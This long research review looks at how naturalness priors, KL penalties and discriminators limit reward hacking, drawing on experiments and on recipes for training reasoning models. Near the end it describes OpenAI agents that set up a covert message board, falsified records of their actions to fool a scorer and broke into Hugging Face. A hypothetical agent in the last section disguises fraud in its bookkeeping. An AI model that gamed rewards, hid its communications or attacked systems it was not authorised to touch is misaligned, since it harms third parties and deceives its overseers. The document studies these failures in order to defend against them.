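- Epidemic: the policy sets the level of lockdown in a simulated population with COVID-19. The proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
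- Insulin: the policy chooses doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The proxy puts the cost of insulin first, and the true reward is the patient's health.
- Text: a language model answers prompts. A small reward model is the proxy, and a larger, more robust one stands in for the true reward.
- Tomatoes: a robot on a small grid waters plants. The proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

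In all five tasks, a policy that optimized the proxy alone did much worse on the true reward than the base policy. In the traffic task, for example, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps. This raised the average speed by keeping the highway clear, but drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

To prevent this, Laidlaw and colleagues penalized the trained policy for differing from the base policy in either its actions or its occupancy measure, which covers both states and actions. They trained a discriminator alongside the policy for the second penalty. The text task didn't need a discriminator because the two penalties are equivalent there.

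The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and insulin. Higher is better.

| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin | Text | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Penalty on actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Penalty on actions, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
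| Penalty on states and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Penalty on states and actions, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The two penalties differed most in the insulin task. Keeping the actions close to the base policy's prevented the disaster but left patients no better off than under the base policy. With the χ² penalty on states and actions, the policy achieved 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have given. Both penalties worked in the traffic task, achieving 73% and 84% respectively. In the epidemic task, the χ² penalty on states and actions achieved only 11%. Staying close to a base policy therefore reliably prevented results much worse than that policy's, but was less reliable for improving on it substantially.

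The choice between χ² and KL mattered less than the choice of what to compare, except in the tomato task. There the χ² policy even beat the policy trained on the true reward, presumably because training on the true reward had not found the best strategy.

These figures somewhat overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers tried many strengths for each penalty and reported the one that gave the highest true reward. A designer without access to that reward couldn't do this. However, the penalties on states and actions also worked over a wider range of strengths, so a designer would be less likely to choose a bad strength.

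The text task is modeled on Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). According to Cohen and colleagues, that study paired a "real" reward with a simpler proxy that agreed closely with it on the base model's output. It then trained models on the proxy and measured their KL divergence from the base model. As the divergence increased, the real reward rose and then fell, roughly following an upside-down parabola.

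Without a penalty, the text model in *Correlated Proxies* ended far down the falling side of the curve, at 9.16. With a penalty, it ended slightly above where it started. The larger reward model was also an imperfect stand-in for the truth. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a model on it directly because they found that enough optimization could game it too.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

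Cohen and colleagues studied a whole conversation instead of a single answer. To see whether their theorem about learned imitators had a practical counterpart, they gave an agent a flawed reward and a strict limit on its KL divergence from a language model.

In the conversation, the agent wrote a teacher's lines and Mixtral, an open language model, wrote a student's. An unmodified copy of Mixtral was also the base policy. After each student reply, a small classifier rated how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this rating as its reward. The conversation ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write.

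An ordinary KL penalty did not work well here. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. The researchers therefore designed a network whose total KL divergence from Mixtral over a conversation could not exceed a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats. With 10 nats, an agent can switch completely to a behaviour that Mixtral would produce once in about 22,000 conversations, and with 20 nats, once in about 485 million.

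The agent with 20 nats learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier rated its empty reply as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. This increased the total reward because the agent received a reward for every reply, and more empty replies fit in a transcript. For example, if a warm exchange takes 40 tokens and scores 0.9, while an empty one takes 8 tokens and scores 0.5, a transcript of 256 tokens has room for 6 warm exchanges, which total 5.4, or 32 empty ones, which total 16. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies.

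Silence used most of the budget in the first few turns and very little afterwards, because once a transcript contains several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, and an agent that stays silent hardly differs from it. The theorem's proof has the same pattern. The agents with 10 nats had too little budget for the change of spacing and did not always manage to stay silent, but they used nearly all their budget on the same strategy.

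The researchers then asked another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts. It rated the base model's teacher better than the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent in 88.7%. It rated the 10-nat agent better than the 20-nat agent in 82.3%. The larger budget therefore produced a worse teacher, but even the smaller one allowed most of the harm.

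Lengthening the conversation without increasing the total KL budget lowered the average KL divergence per token but did not reduce the share of empty replies, which stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. Behaviour can therefore change completely even when the average per token is low, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider the total instead.

They also argue that the agent's behaviour differed more from people's than from Mixtral's. It seems implausible that a teacher in even one in 22,000 real conversations would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had said, for example, "I didn't want to bother you." If such conversations are rarer than that, Mixtral overestimated how common this simple but strange behaviour is, and the agent exploited the error. This argument relies on a judgement about the training data, which they did not measure.

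The experiment supports only part of the researchers' theory, which predicts that near-perfect policies are easy to describe and therefore reachable with a small budget. Silence is easy to describe, but not because it earns a high reward. A silent teacher is also more useless than dangerous, and a reward that was not summed over replies might have avoided the problem. The sample was small, with three agents for each budget after the researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat agent that earned much less reward.

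### Live musical accompaniment

A discriminator trained on real examples compares the policy with the data instead of with a model's predictions. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trace this idea to adversarial imitation learning and AMP. Their paper, *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, applies it to a model that improvises with a musician. The musician plays a melody and the model plays chords, choosing each chord before it receives the corresponding melody note.

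The model first learned to predict the chords in a collection of pop and folk songs. This did not prepare it for live playing, because finished songs rarely contain mistakes and the model had never been trained to recover from one. Reinforcement learning provided that training, with a task reward from networks trained to tell matching melodies and chords from mismatched ones. Under this reward, the model kept repeating a few simple chords that scored well, despite a KL penalty and a separate penalty for playing the same chord more than four times in a row.

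Wu and colleagues then added a discriminator that receives the model's chords and estimates the probability $D$ that they came from a real song. The model receives a reward of $-\log(1-D)$, the formula used in Ho and Ermon's imitation method, and this reward has the same weight as the task reward. Unlike AMP's discriminator, this one receives the whole sequence of up to 256 sixteenth notes, so it can detect repetition, which can't be seen in a single chord change.

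The researchers limited the discriminator's training to keep it from getting too far ahead of the policy. For the first 200 rounds, they updated it once for every five policy updates. After that, they updated it only when the average reward for the model's recent chords was above 1 (a $D$ of roughly 0.63). Over 1,000 policy updates, they updated the discriminator only 67 times, including 27 times after the first 200 rounds.

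The researchers measured harmony as the share of time the melody note belonged to the chord being played, and diversity with a score that estimates the number of distinct chord patterns. They tested the models on melodies from the same collections as the training songs and from a separate collection.

| System | Harmony | Diversity | Harmony, separate collection | Diversity, separate collection |
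|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored diversity to about the level of the original songs without reducing harmony. The second and third systems differ only in the discriminator, so this is a fairly clean test. The gain in diversity was much larger than the variation between three training runs. However, the diversity score is not entirely independent of the task reward, because it uses a network taken from that reward.

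Twelve experienced musicians then played with three systems without knowing which was which. They gave the new system the highest average ratings for how well the chords matched, how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had. Its advantage over ReaLchords, an earlier system trained by reinforcement learning, was statistically significant for adaptation and control. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords." ReaLchords was also trained on fewer songs and without a term that encourages variety, so the ratings do not isolate the effect of the discriminator.

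The discriminator alone did not keep the output well formed. When Wu and colleagues removed all the hand-written penalties, the model produced sequences that broke the format for writing chords, even though no real song does this. Restoring only the penalty for invalid sequences fixed most of the problem. Doubling the discriminator's weight reduced harmony from 0.497 to 0.456 and slightly lowered diversity.

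Wu and colleagues also gave the discriminator the melody along with the chords. Diversity fell from 26.6 to 23.5 and harmony fell to 0.467, even though the right chord depends on the melody. They suspect that the extra information made it easier for the discriminator to memorize particular songs.

### Adversarial rewards for images

Image generators are another application, since Goodfellow and colleagues invented adversarial training partly for images. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Stable Diffusion 3, which generates images from written descriptions. One of their rewards was PickScore, a model that predicts which images people prefer. Optimizing for such a model's score often produces oversaturated colours or other features that raise the score without improving the image.

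The researchers noticed that existing reward models gave low scores to many good images. They collected eight reference images for each description and tracked the average scores of the reference and generated images. They trained the reward model, PickScore, only when the generated images scored higher, which they took as a sign of gaming. In that case PickScore was trained as a discriminator to tell the two groups apart, with the reference images as positive examples.

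| Training | PickScore |
|---|---|
| Original model | 21.70 |
| Reinforcement learning | 22.82 |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | 21.84 |
| Reinforcement learning with an adversarial reward | 22.78 |

The adversarial version scored almost as high as ordinary reinforcement learning, but when twelve evaluators compared images for 100 descriptions, they preferred its image quality in 70% of the comparisons. The KL penalty kept only an eighth of the improvement in PickScore, and Mao and colleagues report that visual quality suffered as well. They found the penalty's strength hard to choose, because a strong penalty restricted learning and a weak one failed to prevent gaming.

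The adversarial reward did not remove every bias in PickScore. The new images beat the original model's for aesthetics in 72.6% of comparisons, but lost some image quality. The researchers then dropped PickScore and trained a small discriminator on top of DINO, a network that had already learned general features of images. This version beat the original model for aesthetics in 72.4% of comparisons and improved image quality and agreement with the description. Its text-rendering accuracy also rose from 0.59 to 0.69, although the reward did not measure this directly.

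They also compared this discriminator with a fixed reward for similarity to the reference images, computed from the same kind of features. People preferred the version with the discriminator for quality in 66.3% of comparisons and for aesthetics in 75.2%. This is further evidence that it helps to update a prior while the policy trains.

For a task that required legible text in the image, the researchers used a fixed measure of similarity to a reference image, because a program that checks spelling can't be trained as a discriminator. Accuracy was 0.91 with or without the similarity reward, but evaluators preferred the aesthetics of images from the model trained with it in 85.3% of comparisons. A fixed comparison with good examples can also reduce gaming, at least over a training run of this length.

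The reference images came from another image generator, Qwen-Image, so the prior's standard for a good image is based on one model's output, and part of the improvement may come from imitating a better generator. But imitation alone did not explain all of the improvement. People preferred the version with the DINO discriminator to one trained by ordinary supervised learning in more than 70% of comparisons.

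A fixed judge can also target particular faults. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image model on several rewards and found distorted objects, duplicated limbs and merged bodies with every reward. They tested existing reward models on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with such faults. HPS, a widely used model of human preference, scored the clean image higher in only 53% of pairs.

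They then used about 200 example images to find the best instruction for asking a general vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The resulting judge was right about 80% of the time. Adding its score to the HPS reward raised realism on a separate benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58, although the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. This judge needs very little data but checks only for the kinds of fault its instruction describes.

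### When KL only slows the gaming down

The PickScore results compare two models with almost the same reward. This is a stronger test than comparing them after the same amount of training, because any penalty that slows learning will make gaming look less severe after a given number of steps. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) made this comparison for KL penalties in image generation. One reward came from GenEval, an automatic check that an image meets requirements such as the number and colour of objects. The model learned to draw the requested objects with simplified or missing backgrounds.

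A KL penalty slowed the growth of the reward, but models trained with and without it gamed the reward in similar ways when they reached similar rewards. If this holds generally, the penalty offers little benefit over stopping training earlier. The evidence is qualitative, since Liang and colleagues judged the images by eye and did not report how often each model gamed the reward.

Adding a model of human preference as another reward gave richer scenes and delayed the gaming, but it returned with long training, so the researchers still recommend stopping early. Combining rewards also lowered the larger model's GenEval score, from 0.98 when it was trained on GenEval alone to 0.92 when it was trained on three rewards together.

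*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for language models that write code. Without regularization, a model learned to exploit the program that graded its answers, and its hacking rate reached 49.8% under the type of system prompt used in training. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the hacking but also lost the accuracy gain from training, leaving accuracy within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's. The paper's own method suppressed the hacking without losing that gain.

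KL penalties can also work poorly when the reward is correct. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained a language model on mathematics problems with known answers. It kept improving on the training problems, but its results on a separate competition, AIME 2024, eventually began to fall. The researchers distinguish this from reward hacking because they wanted correct answers on both sets of problems. The model had come to rely on methods that did not work well on new problems.

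Training resumed from the best version of the model, with a KL penalty for moving away from it. Penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline. A weight of 1.0 prevented it, but the model also stopped improving.

Their explanation is that this form of KL hardly penalizes a model for abandoning things it used to do. Suppose the reference model uses four methods equally often and the new model uses only one. The KL divergence from the new model to the reference is $\ln 4$, or about 1.4 nats. In the opposite direction it is infinite, because the new model never uses three of the reference's methods. As they increased the penalty, the first divergence shrank quickly, while the second remained much larger.

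Huang and colleagues used examples instead of a penalty. For each problem, they added one correct solution from the reference model to the new model's own attempts, and adjusted the training objective to account for the mixture. One model's AIME 2024 score rose from 37.1% to 43.0%, and another's from 37.0% to 48.1%. They also used AIME 2024 to choose which version of each model to report, which probably inflates these gains. But the models' AIME 2025 scores rose too, from 15.2% to 18.1% and from 28.1% to 34.5%.

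### Updating the reward for language models

Some researchers update a language model's reward instead of relying on a KL penalty. *Cooper* (2025) trains the reward model and the policy together and also uses rule-based checks, which are precise but limited. The combination performed better than either kind of reward alone and countered the hacking that often occurs with a fixed reward model.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) have a language model periodically read samples of the policy's output during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. Another model then adjusts the reward by applying these penalties to every answer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward model's score but eventually lowered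 results on outside benchmarks. With the evolving penalties, training could continue for longer and produced better results.

Without the penalties, some of the habits spread to most responses and even to the model's written reasoning, which the reward model did not score. The penalties still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, so training on past exploits had not protected it from new ones.

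Like AMP, these methods correct the reward as the policy changes, but Baldo and colleagues use a language model to detect faults instead of comparing the output with a collection of human examples. That makes the corrections easy to read, but a fault the language model doesn't detect can continue to earn reward.

### Comparison with the robot experiments

Like the work on animation, the music and image experiments show that a discriminator that continues to train can reduce gaming while the policy keeps most of its task reward. The music results also qualify the evidence against frozen priors, because the discriminator helped even though it changed only 27 times in the last 800 rounds. The music policy could already play plausible chords at the start, whereas the animated characters in Mu and colleagues' tests of a frozen discriminator started by flailing. A discriminator probably needs fewer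 corrections when the policy starts close to the reference data.

Recordings helped simulated characters and robots learn new skills, but the music and image models had already been trained on data before reinforcement learning began, so the prior mainly helped preserve what they had learned.

Restricting a policy did not reliably prevent gaming in these experiments. *ASE*'s fixed repertoire of movements largely kept the character from exploiting a frozen discriminator. Cohen and colleagues also imposed a hard limit, but their agent still gamed its reward by staying silent. Mixtral can produce almost any text with some small probability, and the limit was loose enough for the agent to routinely produce a pattern that was very unlikely under Mixtral. *ASE*'s repertoire contained far fewer strange movements. A restriction seems to protect better when the permitted behaviours are few and mostly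 good, but such a restriction would make a language model much less useful.

A discriminator can ignore context when the fault lies in the behaviour itself, but it needs context when ordinary-looking actions lead to harmful results. AMP's discriminator receives no information about the task, and the music discriminator worked better without the melody. The insulin discriminator, however, needed the patient's glucose, because the doses looked almost normal and only their effect on the patient was abnormal.

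The insulin and traffic results address whether natural-looking policies do less damage, which the character experiments did not measure. In these simulations, keeping the visited states close to those of the base policy prevented serious harm because the base policies rarely let glucose go far outside the healthy range or blocked a ramp indefinitely, and because the discriminator had access to the variables that revealed the harm.

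## How closely deployed language models are held to human text

Deployed language models also start from a naturalness prior. Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, most of it written by people. The resulting model gives ordinary sentences much higher probabilities than strange ones. Reinforcement learning starts from this model, and developers can keep an unchanged copy as a reference, which serves as a frozen prior.

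The starting point matters because reinforcement learning can only reward what the model produces. In one training run described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions at each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers in all. A behavior that the pretrained model shows once in a billion answers would probably never come up in that run. A behavior it shows once in 10,000 answers would come up about 500 times, and training would make it more common whenever it was rewarded.

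However, starting from a given model does not keep later training close to it. The KL penalty was meant to do that.

### From human feedback to reasoning models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually subtracted the KL penalty from the reward at every token. As *DeepSeek-R1* explains, the penalty then adds up over the whole response, which may discourage long responses. At 0.01 nats per token, the total is 3 nats for a response of 300 tokens and 200 nats for one of 20,000. This is a problem for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer.

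DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, which keeps the penalty separate from the reward. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's reward $r_i$ becomes an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of right answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely. The KL penalty is a separate term in the training objective, with a weight that DeepSeek set to 0.001.

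That weight is very small. Differentiating the objective shows that a right answer in this example pushes up the log-probability of each of its tokens with a strength of 1.73, while the penalty pushes back on an overused token with a strength of at most 0.001. The penalty could still affect habits that make no difference to the reward, because the opposing pushes from right and wrong answers largely cancel out for those habits.

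DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. It explains that a model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability. After the first replacement, the penalty measures distance from a version that reinforcement learning has already changed, rather than from the pretrained model.

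Small changes can therefore accumulate. If a habit doubled in frequency during each block of 400 steps, each use would add at most about 0.7 nats of KL, but over the run's 26 blocks the habit would become about 67 million times as common. With AMP, by contrast, the recordings stay the same throughout.

### Recipes without a penalty

*DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong for training reasoning models, removed the KL penalty. It argues that training from human feedback aims to adjust a model without moving it far from the original, whereas a reasoning model can move a long way during training, so the penalty is unnecessary. This explains why the penalty gets in the way, but doesn't show that removing it is harmless.

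The recipe avoids learned reward models because they are prone to reward hacking. It relies instead on a reward that is harder to game, giving 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. The researchers converted their mathematics problems so that every answer is a whole number, which a program can check easily.

Being able to check an answer removes one reason for having a prior, but it leaves thousands of tokens of reasoning unspecified, much as a reward for forward speed leaves a humanoid's joint movements unspecified. The researchers found that excessively long answers often contained gibberish and repeated words. They gave long answers more weight in the training objective so that these patterns were properly penalized, and added a penalty for excessive length.

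One remaining restraint is clipping, which limits how much each round of training can change a token's probability, but not the total change over many rounds. *DAPO* raised the limit on increases from 20% to 28% because the lower limit held back rare tokens. A token with a probability of 1% can now rise to 1.28% in one round, instead of 1.2%. If it rose by the full 28% every round, it would pass 50% after 16 rounds. DeepSeek set the limit for its R1 model so high that a token could become eleven times as likely in a single round.

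The full *DAPO* recipe, which removes the KL penalty, scored 50% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 30% for a basic version of group relative policy optimization. The paper credits this gain to five other changes and does not test the effect of removing the penalty. *UloRL* (2025) and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason* (2026) also train reasoning models without it.

Other developers keep a small penalty. Huang and colleagues write that minimal penalties are standard, and give DeepSeek's 0.001 as their example. In their experiments, even a penalty 100 times larger only delayed the model's decline, so removing such a small one may have changed little.

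### Mixed languages in DeepSeek's reasoning

DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, with very little to keep its reasoning in a human style. It skipped the usual stage of training on worked examples because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. It rewarded only correct answers and the required layout. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. The pretrained model had learned from text in both languages, and neither reward depended on which one it used.

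DeepSeek trained R1 to reason in a more human style than R1-Zero. Annotators first rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning to sound more natural and conversational. DeepSeek gave these rewrites to another language model as examples for rewriting more of the reasoning, and people checked the results. R1 was trained on thousands of such examples before reinforcement learning. Later, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 correct solutions for another round of training on examples, leaving out any reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

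It also added a reward for language consistency during reinforcement learning:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}.$$

DeepSeek added this language reward directly to the rest of the reward. A correct answer to a mathematics problem earns 1, and writing 10% of the reasoning in another language loses 0.1. Mixing languages to that extent therefore increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. DeepSeek reports that the language reward slightly reduced performance, but it kept the reward because people prefer reasoning they can read.

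The language reward is a hand-written style term, like the penalties for jerky or asymmetric movement in animation. It takes little compute and is easy to understand, but it measures only one property. Reasoning written entirely in English could earn the full reward and still be confusing or misleading.

Even reasoning that reads naturally may partly reflect how the developer wanted it to sound. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek says R1's style mainly reflects the company's design choices and warns that it may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

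DeepSeek also trained R1 with learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, which are easier to game than checks of mathematical answers. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

### What is known about newer models

These details come from developers who publish their training recipes. Much less is public about the strongest commercial models. *DAPO* stated in 2025 that key details of leading reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, remained hidden.

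A more recent example is an internal OpenAI research model, the main model involved in a security incident at the company. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, describe it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They note that, to protect intellectual property, OpenAI removed some information about how it had trained and used the model. They do not say whether OpenAI used a KL penalty or what reference it would have used.

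Published recipes show that developers can train capable reasoning models with little or no KL penalty, but they don't show what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do now.

The investigators mention that OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' chains of thought, which would rule out a reward like DeepSeek's for language consistency. A common concern is that such training could teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable but no longer reveals what it is doing. But without it, nothing in the reward directly keeps the reasoning readable.

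### Reasoning that reads less like ordinary prose

The reasoning quoted from the OpenAI agents is mostly recognizable English, but very compressed. One agent, considering whether to end its own run to help others, wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Wijk and colleagues found such excerpts hard to interpret without a lot of context. In some of their paraphrases, they marked phrases they weren't sure they understood.

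One commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* thought such reasoning was becoming less readable but was still reasonably clear. The investigators did not compare the agents' reasoning with that of earlier models or with human notes, which can be just as terse. They also chose excerpts for what they revealed about the incident, so the excerpts may not be typical.

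The messages that the agents sent each other look much stranger, with long strings of capital letters, abbreviations and underscores. But the agents wrote them as directory names, which had a length limit, so the messages' odd form is only weak evidence that training had changed how the models use language.

These excerpts, along with R1-Zero's mixed languages and the gibberish in *DAPO*'s long answers, suggest that reasoning can drift from ordinary prose when the reward depends mainly on the result. They do not show how far or how fast this has happened across commercial models.

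### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness, so the task was impossible for many agents.

OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from each other, but the agents shared a service for installing software packages. On July 8 some of them began using it as a message board. About 1,200 agents eventually took part and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it.

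The agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained these flags, so they did not simply submit them. Hundreds of agents worked on ways to make cheating look legitimate, and some falsified small parts of the record of their actions. During this work, about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

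Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it.
- 89 wanted solutions to tasks or records of other agents' attempts.
- 66 wanted credentials or infrastructure that the group could use.

An agent could have several motives. For about 60 agents, the main one was to understand or reach the scorer. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

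This was specification gaming, but the agents wrongly expected a check that OpenAI had not enabled in the scorer. The flags they already had would have earned a full score.

### Did the steps look like ordinary work?

Posting to the message board required only the permissions for installing packages. OpenAI reports that agents had built an earlier board in May with credentials it had given them for that purpose, without exploiting any vulnerability. During the attack, some agents described malicious changes in dull terms, such as a metadata test. They also assigned tasks, shared code and reported progress, much as a software team would.

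Other steps were plainly attacks. Agents used other people's credentials, uploaded malicious datasets and ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers. Many recognized that this was outside their task, but their objections rarely changed what they did. One noted that the user had authorized only the target server, and another refused to take part because the activity was malicious.

But this was a test of hacking, so many attack techniques were part of the assigned work. The break-in was often abnormal because of its target, so a prior would have needed information about which systems the agents had permission to attack.

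The activity also looked less ordinary in bulk than one action at a time. Wijk and colleagues estimate that, in the part of the package service that held the main message board, fewer than 5% of the entries that weren't messages looked like the result of legitimate use. But people don't always intervene when they notice an unusual pattern. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity by agents in an earlier ExploitGym run. OpenAI's staff traced it to the test and to an improvised message board, but advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

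The message board may also have made joining the attack on Hugging Face seem normal to the agents. A language model's predictions depend on the text in its context, as with the silent teacher's empty turns, and the board was full of agents taking part in the attack. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been using the board joined the attack.

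If this explanation is right, a KL penalty would have discouraged joining only weakly, because joining would also have been fairly likely under the reference model. Nobody has tested this. One researcher suggested to the investigators that the agents joined instead because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some settings. OpenAI also reports that it trained the research model while agents had the earlier message board and unintended internet access, so training may have rewarded similar behaviour.

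The investigation could not settle the question. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to examine only July 7 to 13. Their scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training, and they could not run the research model themselves. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although about 5% of the agents involved ran on the same model.

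No one measured how likely the agents' actions were under a pretrained model or in records of human security work, so the incident can't show whether a naturalness prior would have prevented the attack. It is also an imperfect guide to deployed systems. GPT-5.6 Sol is publicly available, but the research model was never meant for release, and both ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

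No deployed system allows a clean comparison of training with and without a prior. DeepSeek's two models come closest, but R1 also had new examples, new rewards and extra stages of training, and the KL weight was 0.001 in every run for which DeepSeek reports it. A better test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one with a strong penalty for moving away from the pretrained model and one without. It would then compare how often each copy gamed the reward once they were equally good at the tasks.

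## Whether such priors could constrain more capable systems

No deployed system offers a clean comparison, so the case for using naturalness priors on more capable AI has to rely on small experiments, theory, and argument. The experiments support some steps of that case, but they involved systems that people could still understand and correct.

### Why human examples might help

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a "copycat", an AI that predicts what its user would do in its situation and then does it. If the predictions are accurate, the copycat won't carry out an elaborate plan to take over the world unless its user would. The designer gets this protection without listing the catastrophes to avoid. Christiano finds the idea more sensible than it first appears, but seriously flawed.

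Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitators would very likely not cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any person.

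That argument concerns systems that only imitate. AMP and similar methods also reward results, which creates an incentive to depart from human behaviour. The conclusion applies to these methods only to the extent that the prior outweighs that incentive.

Examples can also take less work to produce than rules. *Correlated Proxies* describes a self-driving car whose reward would have to cover arrival time, passenger comfort and traffic law, among other things. Many of these are hard to measure, and the designer would have to decide how to weigh them. Recordings of careful drivers already contain a reasonable balance. The same paper cites a discouraging result by Skalse and colleagues that, under their definition, a proxy is unhackable only if it is a multiple of the true reward. Experiments with simple bodies support the claim that examples take less work, since 4.5 seconds of a dog's movement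 replaced 13 hand-made reward terms on a robot. Good examples of running a company or a laboratory would be much harder to collect.

A discriminator that trains alongside the policy can also adapt to new exploits. Experiments with animated characters support this, because a frozen discriminator did much worse. However, the discriminator learns about an exploit only after the policy has used it. This delay is harmless in a simulator, but an agent that learns while managing real money may do irreversible damage before the discriminator corrects it.

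### An agent that manages a company's accounts

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its bills and keep its books. The agent earns task reward for each bill it pays on time and for the profit it reports each quarter. A discriminator compares the agent's entries with ten years of entries by human bookkeepers, using the amount, date, payee and description of each one.

The table applies AMP's formula for an ideal discriminator to some ways of gaming this reward, using invented frequencies. If the agent made a kind of entry exactly as often as the bookkeepers did, each entry of that kind would earn 0.75.

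| What the agent does | Share of bookkeepers' entries | Share of agent's entries | Style reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits bills into thousands of payments of a few cents | 0.001% | 90% | 0.00002 |
| Routinely keeps payments just below the limit for a manager's approval | 0.2% | 4% | 0.09 |
| Does the same occasionally | 0.2% | 0.25% | 0.69 |
| Records a few repairs as purchases of equipment | 3% | 3.1% | 0.74 |

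The agent makes the tiny payments because the software counts each one as a settled bill. The prior easily detects them because they look nothing like normal bookkeeping. If the task reward has a suitable limit, training should soon eliminate them.

The last row is ordinary-looking fraud. A company deducts the cost of a repair from its profit at once but spreads the cost of equipment over several years. Recording a repair as equipment therefore raises this quarter's profit. Bookkeepers record equipment purchases all the time, so the false entries lose almost no style reward, however much money they involve.

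The style reward also barely penalises a single disastrous entry. If the agent makes 10,000 entries in a quarter, one that earns no style reward lowers the quarter's total by at most a ten-thousandth of the maximum. As with an animated character that lunges for a third of a second, the penalty depends on how long the odd behaviour lasts, not on how much harm it does.

### When the judge is weaker than the policy

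These figures assume an ideal discriminator, but a real one can penalize only the differences it detects. If it can assess the wording of an entry but not the arithmetic, the agent will learn to write plausible descriptions of incorrect sums.

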